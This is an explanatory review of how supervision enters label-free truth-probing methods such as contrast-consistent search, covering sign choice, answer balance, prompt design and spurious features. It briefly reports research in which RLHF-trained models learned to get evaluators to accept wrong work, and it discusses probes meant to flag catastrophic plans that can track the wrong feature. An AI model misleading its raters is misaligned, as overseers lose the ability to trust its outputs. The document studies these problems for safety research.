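# How much supervision is hidden inside methods described as unsupervised or label-free

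## What counts as supervision, and five places where it can enter

In supervised machine learning, people label each example with a recorded right answer or a human judgement, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for structure in examples without labels. *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* (Love, 2026) uses mammograms to show the difference. A radiology student who guesses "tumour" or "no tumour" and then hears the correct answer learns with supervision. A program that groups unlabelled mammograms by their visual features learns without supervision, and its groups may or may not separate the mammograms with tumours from those without.

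Two other forms mix supervised and unsupervised learning. In self-supervised learning, the program takes its answers from the data, for instance by hiding the next word of a sentence, predicting it and comparing the guess with the real word. Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled dataset with a large unlabelled one. Love describes a continuum in which a learner can put all its weight on predicting the label, spread the weight evenly over every feature of the data, or fall somewhere in between.

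Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, have developed many methods they call unsupervised or label-free. People still choose the data, write the prompts, tune the settings and score the results, sometimes using the correct answers. *Hidden supervision* means human judgement, labels or known examples that shape the result of a method its developers call unsupervised or label-free.

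### Why researchers want to do without labels

A language model is a program that developers first train to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. The result, called a base model or pretrained model, continues whatever text it receives and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then tune the model to follow instructions, a stage called post-training that relies heavily on human judgement. People write answers for the model to imitate, or they rate its outputs and developers train it to produce outputs that earn high ratings.

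In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued for unsupervised methods by pointing to weaknesses in both imitation and reward from human raters. A model trained to imitate people also reproduces their misconceptions, and one rewarded for answers that look right can learn to give wrong answers whose faults the raters miss. They doubted that larger models alone would fix this, because the problem lies in the training objective, which stays the same as models become more capable.

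*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives evidence for the worry about raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The experiment compared an ordinary, imperfect training reward with an "oracle" reward, given only when an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests. Under the oracle reward, correctness went up, while human approval rose slightly or fell. Under the imperfect reward, approval rose much more, and so did the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work.

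Harder tasks make this worse, because nobody can reliably label a proof or a large program that they cannot check. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two responses. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model on easy labelled examples in the hope that the result carries over to hard unlabelled ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no right answers and tries to get the model to apply knowledge it already has. This second approach assumes, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) explicitly states, that pretraining has already given the model rich representations of concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, so later training need only draw them out.

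These methods should also be judged against their purpose, which is to work where no one has the answers. Any help that depends on having the answers will be unavailable there, even if it looks trivial on a benchmark.

### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts one property from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far along that direction the text lies.

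Researchers ordinarily train a probe on labelled texts. Several methods instead train one without labels, using contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in one intended respect. For example, the question "Are cats mammals?" gives the pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of these is true, but the person who writes the pair doesn't need to know which. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, trains a truth probe to give the two texts confident and opposite scores.

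Researchers evaluate a probe by comparing its output with golden labels, the labels that a benchmark treats as correct. Accuracy is the share of examples the probe gets right. AUROC is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and a probe that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two classes very well but scores negatives above positives.

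### Labels, known examples and task specifications

Human input reaches a method in several forms that are easy to confuse. A label records the answer for one example. A known example is an instance of the target behaviour that people found or built before the method ran. A task specification is a description, prompt or rule that defines what the method should look for without labelling any examples.

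One of Canavan and colleagues' tests, in which methods must tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, separates task specification, labels and known examples. The prompt specifies the task by asking whether the commands are suspicious. The unsupervised methods see no labels in training. But in one of the several training sets the researchers prepared, half of the sequences were malicious, and somebody had to find or write those attacks first. These known examples can help a method even without labels, because two groups of equal size are easier to separate than one large group and a few exceptions. Another training set had no malicious sequences, which is closer to the position of a developer who fears an attack that nobody has seen yet.

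People disagree about whether a task specification counts as supervision. *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?* (Odaibo, 2019) takes the broadest view, that all machine learning is supervised to some degree, if only by the data. It argues that a program that has sorted pictures into clusters cannot identify which are cats until a person names the clusters. *Position* (Lao, 2026), which is about computer vision, also counts human choices of data and training objective as supervision, but it would keep the word "unsupervised" and have researchers state what their methods assume.

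Wen and colleagues say that they elicit skills "without any supervision", by which they mean without labels. They still supply a description of what to look for. To train a chat assistant, they had the model judge statements of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm still needs human input such as a task description. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter who had tried to replicate the work credited much of the effect to consistency rules and to "semantic anchors" such as the word "truthfulness". That is one person's impression, without published numbers, but it is what one would expect if the description contributes substantially to the result.

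Wen and colleagues also tested their method on pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. This result gives some support to the narrow view, since a method that had secretly received the labels would have succeeded. It also gives some support to the broad view, because unlabelled data cannot reveal a preference that people do not state and that the model has no reason to associate with the task.

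The broad view is correct, but it puts a method that needs one sentence of instruction in the same class as a method that needs ten thousand graded answers. The narrow view leaves out too much, because a person who chooses the data or the settings with the answers in view can pass on the content of labels without providing any. It is more useful to ask whether people could supply the same input on the tasks for which they want the method. Someone who can't check a proof can still write "Which of these proofs is correct?", but can't assemble an equal number of correct and incorrect proofs. A task specification should therefore be counted as human input, often legitimate, but separately from labels. People can't write such a specification when nobody can describe the failure they are looking for.

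### Five entry points

The first place supervision can enter is the starting model. Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, but one model, T0, had already trained on nine of them, including some of the test items. With ordinary prompting and no probe, T0 got 90.5% right, against an average of 67.2% for the other five. Burns and colleagues disclosed this and left T0 out of their averages. Reliance on earlier training is also common outside language models. Lao and assistants inspected all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title that appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2020 to 2025, and found that a growing share depended on models pretrained elsewhere.

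Supervision can also enter through the data. People can influence data without knowing the correct answers. Lao points out that in web image searches, tigers tend to sit in the centre of the picture and cup handles tend to point right, because photographers like them that way. But balancing a dataset so that each answer is equally common, as Burns and colleagues did, requires someone who knows the answers.

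Prompts and rules can specify only the task, or they can also carry labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues describe a rule that carries labels in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Wen and colleagues' algorithm requires its labels to be logically consistent, and for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the consistency check used the golden labels. If two answers to a question had the same golden label, the algorithm had to give them the same label. So if the model could tell that one answer was false, the rule could determine the labels of other answers the model was unsure about.

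Choosing settings has the longest record of problems. Around 2020, researchers reported that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, which is called few-shot learning. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) noted that earlier work had often used many labelled examples beyond those few to choose the prompt. When they chose among up to 16 prompts per task using only five labelled examples, the chosen prompts fell 5 to 7 percentage points short of the best ones and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best.

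Evaluation is the last place where supervision can enter. Scoring a finished method against golden labels doesn't improve its results, and there is hardly any other way to know whether it works. Supervision enters when someone uses the score to make a choice. When Wen and colleagues compared their algorithm with CCS, they reported the best accuracy CCS reached over all layers of the model and both ways of reading the probe's output. This favoured CCS and was harmless for the comparison they wanted to make, but it overestimates the accuracy CCS would achieve for a user without labels.

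### Eight questions in two groups

A toy example with invented scores shows how much a person still has to decide after an unsupervised method has run. It starts with eight yes-or-no questions, each turned into a contrast pair with a "Yes" version and a "No" version. An unsupervised probe scores both versions, and the table gives the "Yes" score minus the "No" score. Questions with a difference above zero go into group A, and the rest go into group B. The method does not use the last column.

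| Question | Score | Group | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | +2.6 | A | Yes |
| Does ice float on water? | +2.3 | A | Yes |
| Is seven a prime number? | +1.9 | A | Yes |
| Do spiders have six legs? | −0.9 | B | No |
| Is gold a metal? | −1.0 | B | Yes |
| Is Rome in France? | −1.5 | B | No |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? | −1.6 | B | No |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | −1.8 | B | No |

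Somebody chose these eight questions, all of which have clear answers, four "yes" and four "no". If every answer had been "yes", the questions could still have fallen into two groups, but the groups would have reflected something other than truth, perhaps arithmetic versus general knowledge. The mix of topics matters too. If all the "yes" questions had been about animals and all the "no" questions about numbers, the split would have matched topic and truth equally well, and nobody could have told from the scores which one it reflected.

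Researchers also chose the wording. "Yes" and "No" suit these questions, while Burns and colleagues could use "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews. They wrote or adapted between 8 and 13 prompts for each dataset. Wording affects salience, or how strongly a feature stands out in the model's activations compared with others. If every question includes a character's opinion, the groups may reflect agreement with that character.

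Supervision can also enter through the choice of which group means "yes". If A means "yes", the method has answered seven of the eight questions correctly. If A means "no", it has answered only one correctly. AUROC has the same ambiguity. Of the 16 ways to pair a "yes" question with a "no" question, the "yes" question scores higher in 15 (gold comes out just below spiders), which gives 0.94, or 0.06 with the sign reversed. Burns and colleagues sketch a way to choose the sign without labels, but in their evaluations they took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels to measure. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) shows how late labels can be added. Allerbo and Schön fixed all the parameters of several standard models, including neural networks, without labels and added the labels, which were still needed, only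 at the end. The models performed about as well as ordinary ones.

A user with no answer key could settle the sign with one easy question, such as the one about cats, provided the direction means the same thing on easy and hard questions. This takes little effort, but it still uses a label. Choosing the sign by test accuracy uses the whole answer key, and on a small test it also inflates the measured accuracy. If the probe had sorted the eight questions by coin toss, the better of the two readings would average 64% instead of 50%. On 400 questions, as in most of Burns and colleagues' test sets, it would average only 52%.

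Finally, someone has to decide which run to keep, because a probe trained from different random starting points can produce different groups. Burns and colleagues trained CCS ten times and kept the run that best met its own unsupervised objective, which takes no labels. A researcher who used labels to keep the most accurate run could also call the procedure "best of ten". If every run sorted eight questions by coin toss, and the researcher also used the labels to decide which group to call true, the best of ten runs would have about a 52% chance of getting at least seven right.

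## A truth probe trained without labels (contrast-consistent search)

The toy example of the eight questions simplifies a real method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns and colleagues published it in 2022 as evidence that researchers might not need to supply the right answers, because a model's activations may already separate true statements from false ones. Much of the later work on label-free probes extends or tests CCS.

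### How the method works

CCS starts with a set of yes-no questions and a language model whose weights stay fixed. A program turns each question into a contrast pair, with a "Yes" text x⁺ and a "No" text x⁻, and records the model's activations at the end of each text.

The activations of the two texts in a pair differ for two obvious reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. The difference in wording is the same for every question, so it would swamp everything else. To remove it, CCS subtracts the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. The remaining difference within a pair should mostly concern truth.

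The probe is linear. It computes p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where x now stands for the text's centred activations, θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is meant as the probability that the text is true. Since there are no labels to fit, the training objective uses logic. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to one:

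consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

A probe that gave 0.5 to every text would meet this condition perfectly and be useless. A second term therefore penalises hesitation:

confidence loss = [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of the consistency and confidence losses, averaged over all pairs. Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a total of 0.25, and 0.9 for both would give 1.45. But 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" would also give 0.05, so the loss cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood.

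To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates, ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)], and checks whether the average is above 0.5. In the example it is 0.85. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that this rule depends only on whether θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive. The probe therefore only has to put the true member of each pair further along θ than the false one, even if no single boundary separates all the true texts from the false ones.

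### What Burns and colleagues found

The ten datasets covered review sentiment, article topics, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, reading questions and common sense. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer the model assigns the higher probability, and with logistic regression, a standard supervised probe that they treated as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the six models, leaving out T0 because it had already been trained on nine of the datasets.

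| Model | Earlier training on labels | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | none | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | mixed tasks | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| RoBERTa | sentence inference | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | sentence inference | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| UnifiedQA | mixed tasks, then question answering | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

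CCS beat zero-shot prompting by 4 points on average and fell 12.5 points short of the supervised probe. Its accuracy also varied less with prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot prompting.

Another experiment more directly tested whether CCS can recover correct answers from a model's activations when its output is wrong. The researchers put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, such as one saying that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is limited because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format may have lowered the model's accuracy without making it imitate falsehoods.

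### Where people and labels came in

Four of the five models in the table had learned from labelled data before CCS was applied to them. RoBERTa and DeBERTa had trained on MNLI, whose labels record whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI was not among the ten test datasets, but two of them, RTE and QNLI, are also inference tasks. T5's developers had included labelled tasks, among them RTE and QNLI, in its original training. UnifiedQA is a T5 model trained further on labelled questions and answers, including one of the test datasets. In a rough comparison, the supervised probe scored 5 points higher on UnifiedQA than on T5, and CCS scored more than 10 points higher, so the further labelled training seems to have made truth easier to find without labels as well as better represented.

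Burns and colleagues checked whether CCS needs this help, but only on Amazon reviews. DeBERTa without the inference training reached 93.7% there, practically the same as with it. So CCS doesn't need the help to tell positive reviews from negative ones, which is about the easiest of their tasks.

The "unlabelled" data contained information from the labels. Besides balancing every dataset, the researchers used the correct labels to write the questions for the two topic datasets. Each article in DBpedia, an encyclopaedia dataset, belongs to one of 14 topics, and each question offered the correct topic and one wrong topic in random order. Someone with only unlabelled articles couldn't write those questions. They could ask "Is this article about an athlete?" of every article, but if the topics are equally common, only one answer in 14 would be "yes".

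The zero-shot baseline also benefited from the balanced data. The researchers calibrated it by moving the model's threshold until it answered "yes" to half of the questions, which raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. This makes the comparison with CCS fair, but the CCS and calibrated baseline accuracies both apply to a user who already knows that half of the correct answers are "yes".

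Most of the prompts came, with slight changes, from a collection that T0's developers had used to train it. They state the task ("Is the sentiment of this example positive or negative?"), which a user could also do on a hard problem. One experiment, though, did use labels to choose prompts. To find out how few pairs CCS needs, the researchers trained it on a single prompt for each model and dataset, choosing the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy. CCS sometimes did well with only one contrast pair, but that pair used a prompt selected with labels.

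The researchers made other choices without labels. Models such as T5 have an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer, and the researchers took activations from whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss. For UnifiedQA that was the encoder. The choice mattered because adding the absurd prefix lowered the accuracy of a probe on the decoder from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Which group is the true one

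Because the loss is symmetric, it doesn't determine whether a high probe output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues reported whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on each test set, "for simplicity". This choice takes one bit of information from the labels. With the opposite choice, an accuracy of 71.2% would be 28.8%.

The choice also limits what the transfer results can show. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately, which is good evidence that CCS finds something general. But if the researchers chose which side counted as true separately for each test set, by taking whichever scored better, a probe that put truth on one side for reviews and on the other for general knowledge would have scored just as well. That probe would mislead a user who had fixed the sign with one easy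 question.

An appendix to "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" describes a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true sentences. Suppose that "Cats are mammals" and "Rome is in France" land in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and Rome is in France" must be false, and the group it lands in is the false group. If "or" replaces "and", the combined sentence must be true, and its group is the true group. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the model works out whether compound sentences are true and that the probe reads this in the same way as it does for simple sentences.

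Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used this logic to make CCS "fully unsupervised". *CCS on compound sentences* offers evidence on whether the assumption holds, from tests of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B on TruthfulQA answers joined by "and" or "or". For both models, probes trained on simple answers scored about 75% on "and" sentences, close to their accuracy on simple answers. On "or" sentences they scored 64% and 61%, compared with about 56% for untrained random probes and 97% for supervised probes. So conjunctions look usable for this purpose, unlike disjunctions. However, the experiment did not try to choose a sign. Its random probes scored well above 50% on balanced data, which suggests that it also took the better of two readings each time. If so, it could not have detected a sign that flips between simple and compound sentences.

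In practice, researchers have mostly kept using labels to choose the probe's sign. Fry and colleagues took the better of the two readings on the test set and noted that this step was supervised. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, set the sign with a labelled validation set, which at least avoids using the test data for the choice. Wen and colleagues still reported the better of the two readings in 2025. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a CCS software package that avoids the ambiguity through Platt scaling, which converts scores to probabilities by fitting a scale and an offset. A negative scale reverses the sign. People usually fit these two numbers to labelled examples, and when they do, the sign again comes from labels.

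### Why the balance of answers matters

Balancing the data is especially important for CCS because the method subtracts the means, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that truth adds +1 to a text's position along some direction in the activations and falsehood adds −1, and that a share p of the questions have the answer "yes". Before any subtraction, the "Yes" text minus the "No" text gives +2 for a "yes" question and −2 for a "no" question. The "Yes" texts average p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 along this direction, and the "No" texts average 1 − 2p. Once CCS subtracts these means, the difference becomes 4(1 − p) for "yes" questions and −4p for "no" questions. Its average is zero, and its variance is

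p·[4(1 − p)]² + (1 − p)·[4p]² = 16p(1 − p)

| Share of "yes" answers | Difference for a "yes" question | Difference for a "no" question | Variance along truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.0 | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| 80% | +0.8 | −3.2 | 2.56 |
| 90% | +0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 100% | 0 | (none) | 0 |

If the correct answer to every question is "yes", all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) subtracts each group's average to remove the effect of the wording, so in this case it also removes the difference between true and false.

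Imbalance does harm in two ways before that extreme. It makes truth less salient relative to other differences within the pairs. If another feature has a variance of 2, truth is more salient than that feature in balanced data, but less salient once more than about 85% of the answers are the same. Imbalance also shrinks the margin for the more common answer. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each difference, a probe that has found exactly the right direction gets about 98% of balanced questions right. When nine in ten answers are "yes", it gets only 69%, compared with 90% for always answering "yes".

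*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains the argument about means with diagrams and tests it on some of the original models and datasets by removing questions with one of the two answers. On IMDB film reviews, performance dropped considerably once the balance reached 20 to 80. On RTE, it held up until 10 to 90. In the calculation above, truth keeps 64% of its balanced variance at 20 to 80 and 36% at 10 to 90. Some datasets were surprisingly robust, which would make sense if truth has weaker competitors in those datasets.

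On IMDB, AUROC fell along with accuracy. Subtracting the means shifts every question's difference by the same amount, so along a fixed direction it can move the threshold but hardly changes the order of the questions. The fall in AUROC therefore suggests that imbalance led CCS to a worse direction, which choosing a better threshold afterwards would not fix.

The same post gives the safety-relevant example of questions like "Is this plan catastrophic to humanity?", where the answer should nearly always be "no". A developer might try to balance the answers without labels by offering "catastrophic" and "harmless" as choices 1 and 2 in random order. Choice 1 would then be correct half the time, regardless of how many plans are harmless. But the two choices in each pair would also differ in whether they say "harmless", and this feature would be as prominent as truth. If 90% of the plans are harmless,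 a probe that found this feature instead of truth would be 90% accurate but miss every catastrophic plan. Researchers have since run imbalance tests on newer label-free methods.

### The contrast pairs do most of the work

Results in the original paper already suggest that the consistency loss contributes little, although the method's name and most descriptions of it stress logical consistency. Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary the most, to the differences x⁺ − x⁻ after subtracting the means. Using the top direction as a classifier gave an average accuracy of 70.1%, more than 98% of what CCS achieved. A second alternative, which looks for a direction where the differences form two tight clusters, averaged 70.2%.

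A short piece of algebra explains why PCA comes so close. Write a for the score of the "Yes" text along some direction and b for the score of the "No" text. Both average zero after the subtraction of the means, so the variance of their difference is

Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

where E stands for the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is what the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the total when a and b have opposite signs, as the consistency loss demands. Looking for the most variable direction among the differences therefore already favours confident and opposite scores. EleutherAI, a research group that developed a related probe, likewise interprets the term for negative covariance as encouraging consistency under negation.

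Fry and colleagues reached the same conclusion by testing several losses on five datasets, with activations from UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. PCA averaged 73% and CCS 71%, and they credited the success of CCS to the paired data rather than to any particular loss. They also proposed a new loss with one adjustable setting. The probe averaged 72% when they tuned the setting to imitate CCS, and 76% when they used labels to tune it for accuracy. Most of the new loss's lead over CCS therefore appeared only when they tuned the setting with labels, as they acknowledge.

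If CCS works because of the pairs, then it also depends on the person who designs them. That person specifies the task by writing "Yes" and "No" after the same question, which marks the property of interest as the one that flips between the two texts. People can specify the task this way even for questions they can't answer, but the specification works only as well as the pairs isolate truth from everything else that might flip.

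### How well a random direction does

Untrained probes with random weights are a more suitable baseline for the 71% accuracy than the 50% that guessing would give. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports that they averaged 75% on some easy datasets. This can happen because of the sign choice. If truth strongly affects the activations, a random direction will often partly align with it, forwards or backwards. Half of these probes would be right 75% of the time and half 25%, but choosing the better sign for each brings them all to 75%.

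CCS did clearly better than that in Roger's experiments. In the online discussion, one of the developers of CCS pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. The margin was smaller in Fry and colleagues' results, where random probes averaged 64%, CCS 71% and supervised probes 87%. CCS therefore closed less than a third of the gap between random and supervised probes. On GPT-Neo, it did slightly worse than the random probes.

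Roger also tested whether CCS finds one special direction. After training a probe, he forced the next one to be at right angles to it, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy hardly fell. For UnifiedQA with all datasets combined, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. He concluded that identifying the direction that represents the model's beliefs might take at least 20 further bits of information, which would have to come from somewhere. The CCS developer disagreed, because directions at right angles can still sort the questions into the same two groups, in which case it doesn't matter which one a user picks. The benchmark results support the developer, since two probes that are 92% and 91% accurate can disagree on at most 17% of the questions. But the probes could differ far more on questions that people cannot answer, for which nobody has labels.

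Two other results weaken the idea that CCS works by enforcing logic. On new questions, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4. The probes often rated both members of a pair as true, or both as false, but they could still answer correctly because the answer depends only on which member scores higher. Separately, with GPT-J, adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse when it read the last layer, although supervised probes on the same layer still performed well. In the original paper's main experiments, the answer came last so that the same prompts would work for zero-shot answers, and this formatting choice helped CCS with GPT-J.

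### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two parts of the loss separately on five datasets where CCS scores between 87% and 100% with Llama-2-7b. With the confidence loss alone, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With the consistency loss alone, it fell to between 60% and 70%. They found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This helps because any direction with hardly any variation looks consistent, as all its scores are near 0.5 and so every pair adds up to about one. They argue that the important property is *relative* consistency, meaning that the scores in a pair cancel out even though scores vary widely along that direction.

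Stated this way, the problem has an exact solution. Schouten and Bloem build a matrix from the products of each "Yes" activation with its "No" partner and compute its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how strongly the pairs contrast along that direction. The method has no random starting point, so nobody has to choose among runs. That choice can matter with CCS, whose accuracy on one inference dataset ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 runs. The two versions of the exact method scored 82% and 73%.

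Their tests also show that PCA cannot always replace CCS. When they read the activations at the full stop after the answer, PCA on the differences dropped to between 51% and 56% on three datasets, where CCS and the exact method scored above 90%. PCA takes the direction of greatest variance, which at that position was apparently not the direction for truth.

The new formulation removes one source of hidden supervision but leaves others. An eigenvector and its negative are equally valid solutions, so the sign is still undecided. The method also still subtracts each group's mean, so it depends on the balance of answers.

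The eigenvalues can also reveal a problem with the pairs without any labels. If the pairs isolate a single feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for Amazon reviews. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction predicted the right answer 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while the second did so 70% of the time. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the top direction and saw that it tracked sentiment: it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". They had to read the examples to recognise sentiment, and they needed labels to find that the second direction was better.

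## Why a consistency test alone cannot pick out truth

On COPA, the direction that best satisfied the consistency test followed sentiment instead of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had already proved that any feature, even one unrelated to truth, can satisfy the CCS loss as well as truth does. When they changed the prompts in several datasets, CCS and similar methods often picked up random words or a fictional character's opinion.

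### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

Let h(q) be any feature that is either 1 or 0 for each question q. It could be 1 when the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" text of each pair the score h(q) and the "No" text the score 1 − h(q). Theorem 1 is that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and that its answer to every question is h(q). The proof only requires putting the two scores into the formulas:

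consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h(q), 1 − h(q))]² = 0, since one of the two numbers is always 0

answer = ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q)

Of the eight toy questions, the animal probe would answer "yes" to those about cats and spiders and "no" to the rest. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and completely confident, but those about gold, ice and the number seven would be wrong.

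A real CCS probe can only approach scores of 0 and 1, so its loss never quite reaches zero. Theorem 2 covers these imperfect probes. For any probe, and any way of sorting the questions into "yes" and "no", there is another probe with the same loss that sorts the questions that way. This is possible because scores of 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair give the same loss as 0.2 and 0.9. The total loss is an average over the pairs, so swapping the scores for only some questions leaves it unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues changed the scores in a slightly different way and used a corrected loss that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike. In both cases, the loss gives no information about which questions the probe answered correctly.

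The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe. CCS computes every score from the model's activations with a single set of weights, and the activations may contain no direction that matches an arbitrary sorting. If there are more activations than texts, this hardly limits the probe on its training questions, because a linear probe can then fit almost any sorting, but it does limit which sortings carry over to new questions. Which probe training reaches depends on the model, the prompt and the optimisation procedure, so experiments are needed to test whether CCS finds truth.

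### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues worked mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They repeated the tests on T5-11B, which has 11 billion, and on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B tuned to follow instructions. Besides CCS, they tested PCA on the differences within pairs, and k-means, which divides those differences into two clusters.

The random-word test used prompts about whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative. Half of the prompts, chosen at random, had "Banana" added to the end, and the rest had "Shed". With the ordinary prompts, all three methods separated positive from negative reviews well. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes. Supervised probes still did well, so the activations still contained the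 sentiment. On questions about the topic of a text, however, PCA and k-means still found the right answers, and T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected than the other two models.

CCS can find the added word even though both texts in a pair contain it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains this by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features. The table gives each feature the value +1 or −1.

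| End of the text | Answer | Added word | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The added word alone would fail the consistency test, because it has the same value in both texts of a pair. Combining the word with the answer gives a feature that passes, because it changes sign within every pair. Subtracting the means does not remove this feature, since it averages zero over both the "positive" texts and the "negative" ones. A probe for it puts all the "Banana" reviews in one group and all the "Shed" reviews in the other. Truth has the same structure in this dataset, since it combines the answer with the sentiment of the review.

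Real datasets rarely contain anything as artificial as these two words, so the next test used an opinion. The prompt described Alice, an expert whose judgement everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, positive or negative, which the researchers had chosen at random. The question that followed was "What do you think?" On Chinchilla, all three methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. The effect appeared after one mention of the opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several in T5-FLAN-XXL. The probes may not have found Alice's *beliefs*, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a feature that only records whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer would produce the same results.

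In a subtler version, the prompt conveyed Alice's opinion only through examples. In them, Alice named the topics of short texts correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test questions were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on those questions, while CCS still did fairly well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers. The researchers had fixed the sign of each probe using only the other topics, so a user who settles the sign on easy questions and then trusts the probe elsewhere could get the same kind of errors.

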